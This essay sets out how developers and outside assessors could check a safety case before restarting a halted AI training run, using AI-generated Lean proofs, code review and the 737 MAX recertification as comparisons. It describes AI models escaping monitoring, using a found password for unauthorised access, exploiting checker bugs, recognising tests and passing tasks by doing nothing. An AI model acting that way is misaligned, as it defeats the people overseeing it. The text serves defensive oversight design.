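Theoretical computer scientists had to choose among such rules in 2026, when AI made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, chose a form of signed review for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC lets authors and reviewers use language models, but expects reviewers to use them to "support, not replace, their judgment" and to describe in each review how they used them. Under its *Call for Papers*, all authors must be human and are fully responsible for what they submit.

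STOC authors also have to show that they understand their work. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the main ideas. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though, and an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. A developer could improve on this by having the people who sign a safety case defend it live, without AI help, by answering questions they haven't seen in advance.

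STOC limited each author to five papers, partly so that its 99-member committee could discuss submissions properly. The conference had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November, before the video deadline, it listed 1,665. That is about 17 per committee member, compared with 8 if the number had stayed at 800. At 25 minutes each, the videos alone would take about 690 hours to watch.

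WG 2027, a smaller conference on graph theory in computer science, forbids reviewers to upload papers under review to generative AI tools. This is stricter than STOC's rule but still doesn't ensure review without AI help, since a reviewer could ask a model about a theorem without uploading the paper.

### How people checked the Aaronson-Ambainis proof

Early in November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepted the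 proof.

The researchers Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter version for experts. They were well placed to find a mistake because they had proved a special case of the conjecture in August. *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that Jim Halverson also checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. Halverson had co-led the project at PSI, so his check was not external.

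Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, believed the AI proof of it before he understood the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gave two reasons: the proof had a Lean certificate, and human experts had gone over it and understood it. These two checks are unlikely to share an error, because a persuasive but wrong paragraph might fool a human reader but would have no effect on Lean, and a bug in Lean would not make a bad argument look good to an expert.

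The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October was much harder to read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her first reaction, quoted in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), was that the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra what one component of the proof guaranteed, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. According to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), she probably understood the proof as well as anyone after studying it closely for weeks with several other experts and GPT-6 Astra.

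Moshkovitz's work would satisfy signed review but not unrelated-AI review, because she used an OpenAI model to understand an OpenAI proof. The risk was small because the result also had a Lean proof, but most claims in a safety case have no comparable check. If a halted model helped write a case that people could understand only with that model's explanations, reviewers should send it back for rewriting.

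### What Lean guarantees

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument down to the basic rules of logic. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks each step, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Lean therefore provides a check that is independent of the halted model, though not a human one. People could not check every step themselves. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines, while Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

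If the kernel works correctly, Lean's acceptance guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't guarantee that the formal statement says what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

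In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof. It would be more dangerous to write a condition that no number satisfies, such as "*n* ≥ 3 and *n* < 3". The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of something worthless.

People therefore have to read the statement, which can be long. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part defining the 26 exceptional groups. He also noted that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with accompanying Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who heard only that a paper came with Lean code could easily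 have assumed so.

A formal proof may differ from the written proof that people read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not match the written proof. The case for restarting training could have the same defect if its summary described one experiment and its code ran another.

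#### The Riemann hypothesis and the bugs in the checkers

People have very little to read when a formal proof's statement is short and already vetted. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, without anyone having to understand the argument first. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

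Claude also had a part in the checking. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who was among the first to compile the proof, states in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he ran his checks with Claude Code. But the verdicts came from Lean and other checkers, and many people repeated the work, so a false report from Claude would have stood out.

The kernel can be wrong. In July, the release notes for Lean (2026) described a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had recently contained a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers with unrelated faults protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a model that searches for a way past both.

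Lean's developers fixed the bug and encouraged people to write more checkers. By December there were 36, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). One of them, his own con-leche, is formally verified. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* announces a bet that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention.

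### Mistakes in the human answers

The proof checker Lean can't check most scientific work, so people usually compare a model's answer with their own, which works badly if theirs is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and its results suggest that the best agents can accurately do the concrete calculations such research requires. When a model is that good, a disagreement with the answer key may well come from a mistake in the key.

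Such mistakes can be common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark. The audit attributed 86 of the 98 rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 47% to 79%.

Human reviewers should therefore be willing to change their verdicts, and they should recheck a random sample of passes as well as failures. If they recheck only the answers marked wrong, corrections can raise the score but never lower it, because reviewers won't find wrong answers that were marked right by a faulty key. Similarly, a developer that rechecks only its monitor's alarms after a halt will find the false alarms but none of the escapes the monitor missed.

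AI can also find mistakes in human work quickly. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. The comparison with Conrad is loose, since many more people read the draft once it was public. The episode is still a good argument for review by unrelated AI models, because the models came from more than one source and a mathematician can check a reported gap in a proof without trusting the model that found it.

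### Code review when AI doubles the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, or proposed code changes. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and so did the number of approvals without a comment from the reviewer. Late in the study, the company started sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, so many no longer had to wait for a person.

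The code did not obviously get worse. Changes per developer rose to 1.8 times their previous level, while changes that undid earlier work rose to 1.4 times, so the share that undid earlier work fell by about a fifth. This is fairly encouraging for ordinary software. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a fault, and the faults that matter most after a halt may be ones that nobody has noticed.

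*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI research code. Someone other than the code's author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use. The review rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

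These studies can't establish that AI caused careless reviewing, but the interviews in *Level Up!* suggest that people may first face more code and then turn to AI to keep up. Reviewers required to work without AI would face the same pressure to use it if a developer handed them thousands of pages. STOC tried to protect its reviewers by limiting what each author could submit. A restart agreement could similarly limit the length of the safety case and the number of separate claims in it.

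### Measuring how much reviewers miss

The two code-review studies compared different people and different time periods and did not randomly assign reviewers to work with or without AI, so they can't show whether reviewers find more flaws with AI or without it. A developer could test this on its own reviewers before it needs them by planting known flaws in old safety cases, giving AI help to a random half of the reviewers, and counting the flaws found and the false alarms in each group. The planted flaws should include some made by an AI system, because reviewers may be used to looking for human mistakes.

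A developer can also estimate how many real flaws remain by having two teams review the same case separately. Suppose an unaided team finds 12 genuine flaws, a team using an unrelated model finds 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The second team found 9 of the first team's 12, or 75%. If it found all flaws at that rate, its 15 would be 75% of the total:

total flaws ≈ (12 × 15) ÷ 9 = 20.

The teams found 18 different flaws between them, so about two remain.

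The estimate depends on the teams working independently. If both had used the same AI, it might have led them to the same flaws. Suppose the second team's list of 15 included all 12 flaws the first team found. The formula would then give (12 × 15) ÷ 12 = 15, the number already found, and the review would look complete even if five flaws remained. The estimate is also too low when some flaws are hard for everyone to see, so developers should treat it as a minimum.

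### What people can check after a halt

Unaided reviewers can check the definitions in a restart case, which deserve as much attention as a formal statement in Lean. In September, OpenAI's monitor sometimes classified a model as not having reached the internet because the model had obtained nothing useful. This is the same kind of mistake as Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's theorem, since the check tested something slightly different from what people cared about. A careful reader could have objected to such a definition without reading any logs.

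People can also judge the design of an experiment. They can check whether the developer set the pass mark before getting the results, whether a repeated training run changed only one thing, and whether somebody listed the more alarming explanations for what went wrong. Answering these questions takes experience and time to think, but the relevant documents may be short.

Samples of the raw records are manageable too, provided that the reviewers draw them at random from the complete archive. If the training team or a model chooses the sample, the reviewers learn only about the records that someone wanted them to see. A random sample gives a good idea of how common a problem is, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If 10 records in a million contain an escape attempt, the chance that a sample of 3,000 includes any of them is

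1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, people would have to read about 259,000 records.

Ordinary programs can search all million records for any event that has an exact definition. A short script can list every connection to an address outside an approved set, for example. People can read the script, and its output doesn't depend on any model's judgement, so this kind of check is the closest thing to Lean that most restart cases will have. No such script can find every attempt to mislead a grader. For that, reviewers need help from an AI, preferably one unrelated to the halted model.

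A model's internal activity is even harder for people to review without AI help. It consists of enormous quantities of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading, and Anthropic already uses an AI investigator to examine it. People can still test a specific claim about this activity by checking its consequences, as Anthropic did when it suppressed a signal associated with being in a test. But they can't confirm unaided that the developer has found every such signal.

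## The return of the Boeing 737 MAX to service

Between 2019 and 2021, aviation regulators had to decide whether to let an aircraft fly again after its maker had already been wrong about its safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s despite its larger engines. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the air.

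Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a revised pilot procedure for unwanted nose-down movements and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The procedure depended on crews recognising the problem and reacting in time, and a second 737 MAX crashed four months later. Europe grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, and the United States did so the next day.

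### How Boeing staff came to approve Boeing's work

US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification work independently, but did not object to delegation itself, which most regulators use. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

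MCAS became much more powerful during development, but Boeing did not consistently update the safety analyses. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for training was not fully aware of the system. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A House committee was harsher, describing a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*.

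A second regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had approved the aircraft, but this added little protection. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says nobody had adequately drawn the agency's attention to MCAS as a new or critical function. The agency had concentrated on the features that others had pointed out to it.

### What the FAA took back and what it left to Boeing

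For the return to service, the FAA itself made every decision on whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules. The FAA (2020) reported that more than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time and spent over 60,000 hours on it. Boeing had to submit certification plans, test reports, software records and a single safety analysis covering MCAS and the systems connected to it. With that analysis, the FAA could trace a failure from one system to another without Boeing's design software.

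The FAA judged the evidence, but Boeing produced most of it. Boeing developed all the data and did all the analyses and tests cited in the FAA's report, except where the report states otherwise. The FAA did about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing.

FAA staff used Boeing's engineering simulator to imitate two very unlikely hardware faults in the flight control computer, and found the resulting nose-down movement unacceptable. Boeing reclassified the faults as catastrophic and redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight control computers monitored each other.

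The order of events is in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Initial failure tests of the two-computer design end |
| December 2019 | Airline crews take part in workload tests |
| Week of 29 June 2020 | FAA and Boeing fly the certification tests |
| 13 August 2020 | Final failure tests end |
| 14 September 2020 | Final software audit ends |
| 22 September 2020 | Regulators from four jurisdictions finish evaluating pilot training |
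| 16 October 2020 | Boeing submits its final design documents |
| 17 November 2020 | FAA approves the design |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding order |

The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, also took the new training and flew the aircraft for two hours on 30 September. This may have reassured passengers, but a two-hour flight could add very little evidence about rare failures.

### The technical board that approved an early version

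The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board to challenge the assumptions of Boeing and its own certification office. The board's members came from the US Air Force, NASA, a federal transport research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original approval. Their final report is in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020).

In May 2019, the board examined the software records and found strong evidence that the software met its requirements, but it had assumed those requirements were complete. A more detailed safety analysis then led Boeing to change the requirements, and the software had to be reviewed again. The first review could be sound and still miss the danger, much as Lean can verify a proof of a badly stated theorem.

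The board set 11 conditions for the return. One was a full explanation of how an error had entered an earlier safety analysis, because without it nobody could tell whether the new design contained similar errors. The board also tested Boeing's original assumption that repeated unwanted MCAS activations were no worse than one because the pilot would fully correct each. Its pilots found that keeping control took considerable attention and repeated corrections.

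Boeing's simulator limited what the board could find because it did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots use to adjust the tail if the electric system is off. This mattered because one of the Ethiopian pilots had reported that manual trim was not working. The board accepted Boeing's flight data and analysis instead. The FAA flew its own tests of the wheel forces, which gave the decision-makers a check that did not depend on the simulator.

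### Pilots from several countries

In December 2019, crews from three US airlines and Aeromexico flew realistic failure scenarios in a simulator. Nobody told them which actions to take, and European and Canadian specialists observed. But Boeing chose the scenarios, and the FAA accepted them rather than writing its own.

The test also used only four crews, each of which flew at least four of seven scenarios, for a minimum of 16 runs. Even if all 16 had gone perfectly and counted as independent trials, the true failure rate could still have been about 17%. The redesign made the small sample less worrying, because the FAA required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly a crew carried out an emergency procedure. It also concluded that no failure of the revised system needed exceptional skill or an immediate reaction. A restart is easier to defend if it removes a doubtful assumption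 than if it relies on a small test of that assumption.

Regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union held a larger evaluation of the proposed training at London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020. They concluded that 737 MAX pilots needed special instruction, including simulator sessions. An FAA board had earlier found flight training unnecessary, but it had evaluated an earlier version of the software and made its finding conditional on the design staying the same.

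### Separate tests in Europe and Canada

*Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (Business Traveler USA) lists four conditions that EASA set for the 737 MAX's return to service. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve Boeing's changes, crews had to receive better training, and the design had to pass a wider independent review. EASA assigned around 20 experts to the work over about 20 months (EASA, 2020).

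The wider review checked the autopilot, displays, warning systems and other parts of the flight controls for weaknesses like those of MCAS. EASA's pilots reran some of the failure scenarios that Boeing had analysed and got different results from those in Boeing's documents. They found no unsafe condition, but this outside replication was still useful. It led EASA to require Boeing to improve its method, and it gave EASA a reason to trust Boeing's other predictions less.

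EASA then tested how sensor failures affected approaches that require very precise navigation, which Boeing had not tested adequately. The results did not fully meet EASA's objective, so it banned the 737 MAX from flying such approaches in Europe. For the minimum height at which the autopilot could be used, EASA assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise a problem, compared with half a second in Boeing's original approval.

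AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quoted EASA's director, Patrick Ky, as saying that the agency did its own tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us". That was true except for one failure case, where EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests because the pandemic had limited access to Boeing's simulator. EASA disclosed this and planned to complete the work after the aircraft returned to service.

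The regulators disagreed about the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. A failed sensor can set it off falsely and keep it going, which distracts the crew. Some foreign regulators wanted to let pilots silence it by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA ran 42 test cases and found that pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. Pulling the wrong breaker could also create new hazards. The FAA rejected the idea, but to reduce the crew's workload, EASA included it in its procedure. Canada, which allowed flights again in January 2021, also gave pilots the option.

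Both positions are defensible, and the disagreement is some evidence that the regulators made their own judgments. But they all reviewed the same data from Boeing, and much of their testing used Boeing's simulator. If the data and the simulator had contained the same mistake, several regulators could have repeated it.

The table compares the main steps with the rules for restarting AI training.

| Step | Who chose the tests | Closest rule |
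|---|---|---|
| FAA review of Boeing's evidence | Mostly Boeing, under plans the FAA accepted | Separating producers from judges |
| Airline crew tests | Boeing, with FAA acceptance | Separating producers from judges |
| Technical board's simulator sessions | Boeing's test plan, with additions by the board | Partly tests chosen by the examiner |
| EASA's rerun of failure scenarios | EASA, from failures Boeing had analysed | Outside replication |
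| EASA's navigation tests | EASA | Tests chosen by the examiner |

Of the four strengths of check, the FAA spent the most time on reading the evidence, but several of the most useful discoveries came from reruns and new tests. The wider review also revealed wires in the tail control system that were too close together, so that one fault could have caused an unwanted movement. The original certification should have caught this, and a restart review limited to MCAS might have missed it again.

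### The cost and the criticism

The US grounding lasted 616 days. The European one lasted 687 days and ended on 27 January 2021. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that customer compensation and production costs from the grounding would exceed $18 billion. The review took this long partly because Boeing had to redesign the software and then change it again after the board's first approval. A developer that planned for a pause as short as OpenAI's in 2026 would have no time to discover that an approved fix needed more work.

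In December 2020, a month after the FAA lifted its order, a Senate committee accused Boeing of having "inappropriately coached" FAA test pilots in a simulator. The test was meant to show whether pilots could react quickly to the faulty software (Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max*, 2020). The committee also alleged that FAA and Boeing officials had decided the outcome beforehand to confirm a long-held assumption about pilots (VOA's *Boeing 'Inappropriately Coached' Pilots in 737 MAX Testing, US Senate Report Says*). The FAA defended its review and said the committee's report contained "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" (DW's *Boeing 737 Max cockpit testing criticized*).

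Even the date of the test is unclear. The Anchorage Daily News puts it in July 2019, but a passage of the report quoted in WNYC's *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review* places it more than a year after the second crash. If the coaching happened, the test could not show how an unprepared pilot reacts. It would also mean that Boeing had influenced the people judging its aircraft even after the FAA had stopped delegating the decisions. It would not by itself overturn the decision to return the aircraft to service, because the final design no longer depended on fast reactions and other regulators had run their own tests.

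In a February 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the FAA's system for overseeing Boeing's delegated staff could identify future high-risk problems. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects under a 2011 agreement, and that it would now judge US aircraft more independently.

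### Where the comparison with AI fails

An aircraft behaves the same whether or not a regulator is watching, so the FAA could agree every test with Boeing in advance without affecting how the aircraft behaved. A manufacturer can build a machine that detects a test, as some carmakers did to cheat on emissions, but people have to design that deception and investigators can look for it in the code. The pilots in a 737 MAX test can recognise it as a test, which is why coaching them matters. A halted AI model may also recognise a test, even if nobody has coached it.

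The 737 MAX also differs from a halted model because the aircraft could not influence its own safety analysis. Regulators had to worry about Boeing's engineers, managers and tools, and could address much of that concern by taking decisions away from the company and asking for its data. If a halted model had written the analysis or graded the tests, the same steps would not remove its influence from the evidence. Airlines also installed the same version of the software that had been tested, whereas a model changes as soon as its training resumes.

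Regulators also had far more experience to draw on than any developer has for a new frontier model. Worldwide, airliners averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the previous generation of 737s had flown more than 190 million hours. If a particular failure had never occurred in that time, its rate would be below about one in 63 million hours by the rule used earlier for clean trials. That experience could also mislead regulators, because the older 737s did not have MCAS.

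The regulators' doubts mattered because they had the legal power to keep the aircraft grounded. The 737 MAX could not return to US passenger service until the FAA lifted its order, and FAA approval did not end the grounding in Europe. The FAA also kept the authority to certify each 737 MAX built during the grounding and planned to inspect every one in person. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to resume training in August and October 2026.

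## The four rules applied to one hypothetical restart

The developer, the halt and the test results in this example are fictional, but most of the prices are real. Suppose a developer stops a large RL run because the model, while doing routine programming tasks, found a password and used it to log in to a machine it had no permission to use. The developer now wants to resume and makes three claims:

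- The access claim is that the repaired model attempts unauthorised access in fewer than 1 in 1,000 agent sessions.
- The fix claim is that a change to the training, which the halted model proposed, removes the cause of those attempts.
- The containment claim is that the training environment is secure.

If the full run consists of a million sessions, a model that barely meets the access claim could still make nearly 1,000 attempts, and the environment would have to stop every one. Testing a training fix requires some training, which would be reckless in an environment that might leak. The developer therefore has to establish containment first, then the fix, then the access rate. OpenAI followed a rough version of this order in August. Help Net Security reported that the company kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to validate its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

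Under the fictional agreement, an outside assessor can declare any of the three claims unproven, and training stays halted until the developer has proved them all. The contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 give no assessor that power.

### Before anyone runs a test

The developer starts by sealing the logs and listing every use of the halted model. Each entry records the task, the output, who relied on it and whether somebody can redo the work without the model. Suppose the three important entries show that the halted model proposed the fix, summarised the incident for executives, and labelled 8,000 examples that the developer used to train its monitor. The developer can keep the proposal because people can test it. A person rewrites the summary from the original logs. The developer has to replace the monitor because it may have learned to overlook whatever the halted model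 overlooked.

Next, the assessor writes the criteria. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors be able to define the measures themselves rather than only confirm the ones a company has picked, and that companies have a chance to correct factual errors. Here the developer gets three days to object in writing, and both sides sign before anyone has seen a result.

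The definition of "attempt" matters most. It includes attempts that fail and attempts that succeed but gain the model nothing, because OpenAI's September monitor got this wrong.

The criteria also have to define which sessions count. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a model that failed to engage with its task in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by refusing repeatedly. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions an agent that passed 38% of the tasks in a customer-service test by doing nothing. Sessions in which a model never starts work are clean, but they don't show how it behaves at a barrier. If 30% of 3,000 clean sessions were like that, only 2,100 would be informative, and the bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 700. A session should therefore count only if the model works until a barrier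 blocks it. Sessions in which it then gives up still count, because giving up at that point is the right behaviour.

The signed plan assigns the work like this:

| | Containment | Fix | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may produce the evidence | Security engineers outside the training team | Researchers who did not train the halted model and do not use it | The outside assessor |
| Hidden test | Planted flaws and surprise stop drills | Kinds of barrier that the repaired training did not include | 3,000 fresh scenarios, used once |
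| Who repeats it | An outside team attacks the environment | The assessor retrains one pair of models | A second assessor rescores every log and runs 300 new sessions |
| What people read unaided | The network rules and the list of allowed connections | The proposed change, the code that implements it and the rival explanations | 300 sessions drawn at random, and every flagged session |
| If the checks disagree | One working escape outweighs any number of clean reports | The claim fails as written | The claim is unproven until somebody explains the difference |

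### Testing the environment

"Secure" is too vague to test, so the criteria replace it with two specific requirements. The outside team must search for three weeks without finding a way to reach the internet or another task, and the run must stop automatically within a minute of an escape. METR and Redwood Research also had three weeks to attack OpenAI's monitoring.

To learn how far a report of no escapes can be trusted, the assessor plants 20 flaws without telling the attackers. If the attackers find all 20, the assessor can be 95% confident that they find at least 86% of flaws like these, but they could still be missing about one in seven.

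Stop drills give more certainty for less effort. An engineer sends a harmless signal that looks like an escape and checks whether the run ends. After 300 successful drills, the failure rate is probably below 1%. Such drills might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's automatic stop before a model escaped in September.

The halted model may join the attack from an isolated copy of the environment, but only the holes it finds count as evidence.

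### Testing the fix

The agreement limits the halted model's contribution to a proposal that fits on one page, such as "penalise the use of any password the model was not given, even when the task succeeds". The halted model may not write training data for the repaired model, because people could miss a hidden trait in the data.

Before training anything, the researchers write their own list of what else might explain the attempts. They then train five small versions with the change and five without, all from the same earlier checkpoint, and run 400 sessions with each. They use five pairs because two training runs can differ by luck. If the change did nothing, the version with it would still do better in all five pairs about 1 time in 32.

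Suppose the unrepaired versions attempt unauthorised access in 2% of sessions, or about eight in 400, and the repaired ones never do. That is strong evidence that the fix works at this scale. If the unrepaired versions had also made no attempts, the experiment would have failed to reproduce the fault, and the comparison could not show whether the fix works.

Suppose the repaired versions win all five pairs when the barrier is a password, but only two of five when it is a network rule. The change has probably taught them to leave passwords alone without making them respect restrictions in general. The developer could prove a narrower claim about passwords, but that claim would not justify a restart.

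A fix that works on small models may do nothing for a large one, as Anthropic found when it tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4. The developer therefore applies the fix to the halted model in one short, contained run, and the assessor uses the resulting version for the access test.

### Testing the access rate

Under the rule for clean trials, 3,000 sessions without an attempt would support a limit of 1 in 1,000. At 15 minutes per session, reading them all would take one person 750 hours, or about 19 working weeks. Reading 300 would take 75 hours, but 300 clean sessions would support a limit of only about 1 in 100.

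Fifteen minutes per session may be too little. Many of the transcripts that UK AISI analysed ran to more than 10,000 words, which would take more than 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At 40 minutes each, 300 sessions would take 200 hours and all 3,000 would take 2,000 hours.

Software therefore has to review the remaining sessions. Ordinary programs search for connections and logins outside the permitted set, and AI reviewers unrelated to the halted model look for less obvious attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found it infeasible to read every transcript by hand. It had three AI models score each transcript for cheating, and reported cases where their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025).

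Averaging the reviewers' scores works for estimating how common cheating is, but it could hide a rare attempt. If one reviewer is certain and gives a 10 while the other two each give a 1, the average is 4 and the case is dropped. In the restart, a high score from any one reviewer sends the session to a person.

The assessor also mixes in 60 sessions containing real attempts, made by a model trained to misbehave. If the reviewers catch all 60, they probably catch at least 95% of similar attempts. To allow for the 5% they might miss, the test needs about 3,150 sessions instead of 3,000.

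#### When a good model fails

Requiring no attempts will also reject some models that meet the claim. A model with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 sessions without an attempt. The parties could instead agree to run 4,750 sessions and allow one attempt, which supports the same limit.

| True rate of attempts | Chance of passing with 3,000 sessions, none allowed | Chance of passing with 4,750 sessions, one allowed |
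|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |

They have to choose which test to run before it starts. If the developer runs the smaller test, sees one attempt and only then adds 1,750 sessions, a model whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing, about one and a half times what the plan allowed.

#### When the assessors disagree

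Suppose the first assessor finds no attempts in 3,000 sessions, and the second finds one in 300. Together they have one in 3,300, which supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 700. The access claim could still be true, because a model that makes attempts in exactly 1 in 1,000 sessions would produce at least one in 300 sessions about 26% of the time. But the developer has the burden of proof, so training stays halted. The developer investigates the attempt, the assessors retire the scenarios the developer has now seen, and any new test uses fresh ones.

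The dispute might instead be about whether the model's action was an attempt at all. Two people read the session without AI help and without knowing each other's verdict. If they disagree, a third reader from outside the company applies the written definition. If the definition doesn't settle the matter, the session counts as an attempt. This rule is harsh on the developer, but without it the developer would benefit from vague definitions.

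### The bill

The price of a session depends mostly on its length. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance agents, estimates $57 for 200 short runs on Claude Opus 4.8, or 29 cents each. Hugging Face reports about $40,000 for 21,730 runs on a mix of agent benchmarks, or $1.84 each. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50.

Hard tasks cost far more. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. *TraceBench* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If 97% of the tokens are input, as in *CFAgentBench*, a 10-million-token session costs $56 before any discount for repeated text. A developer would pay less than these public prices to run its own model, though its newest model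 might need more computing.

Writing the scenarios costs more than running them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build training environments, and heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A website replica costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. These prices are for training tasks, but writing a hidden safety scenario is similar work.

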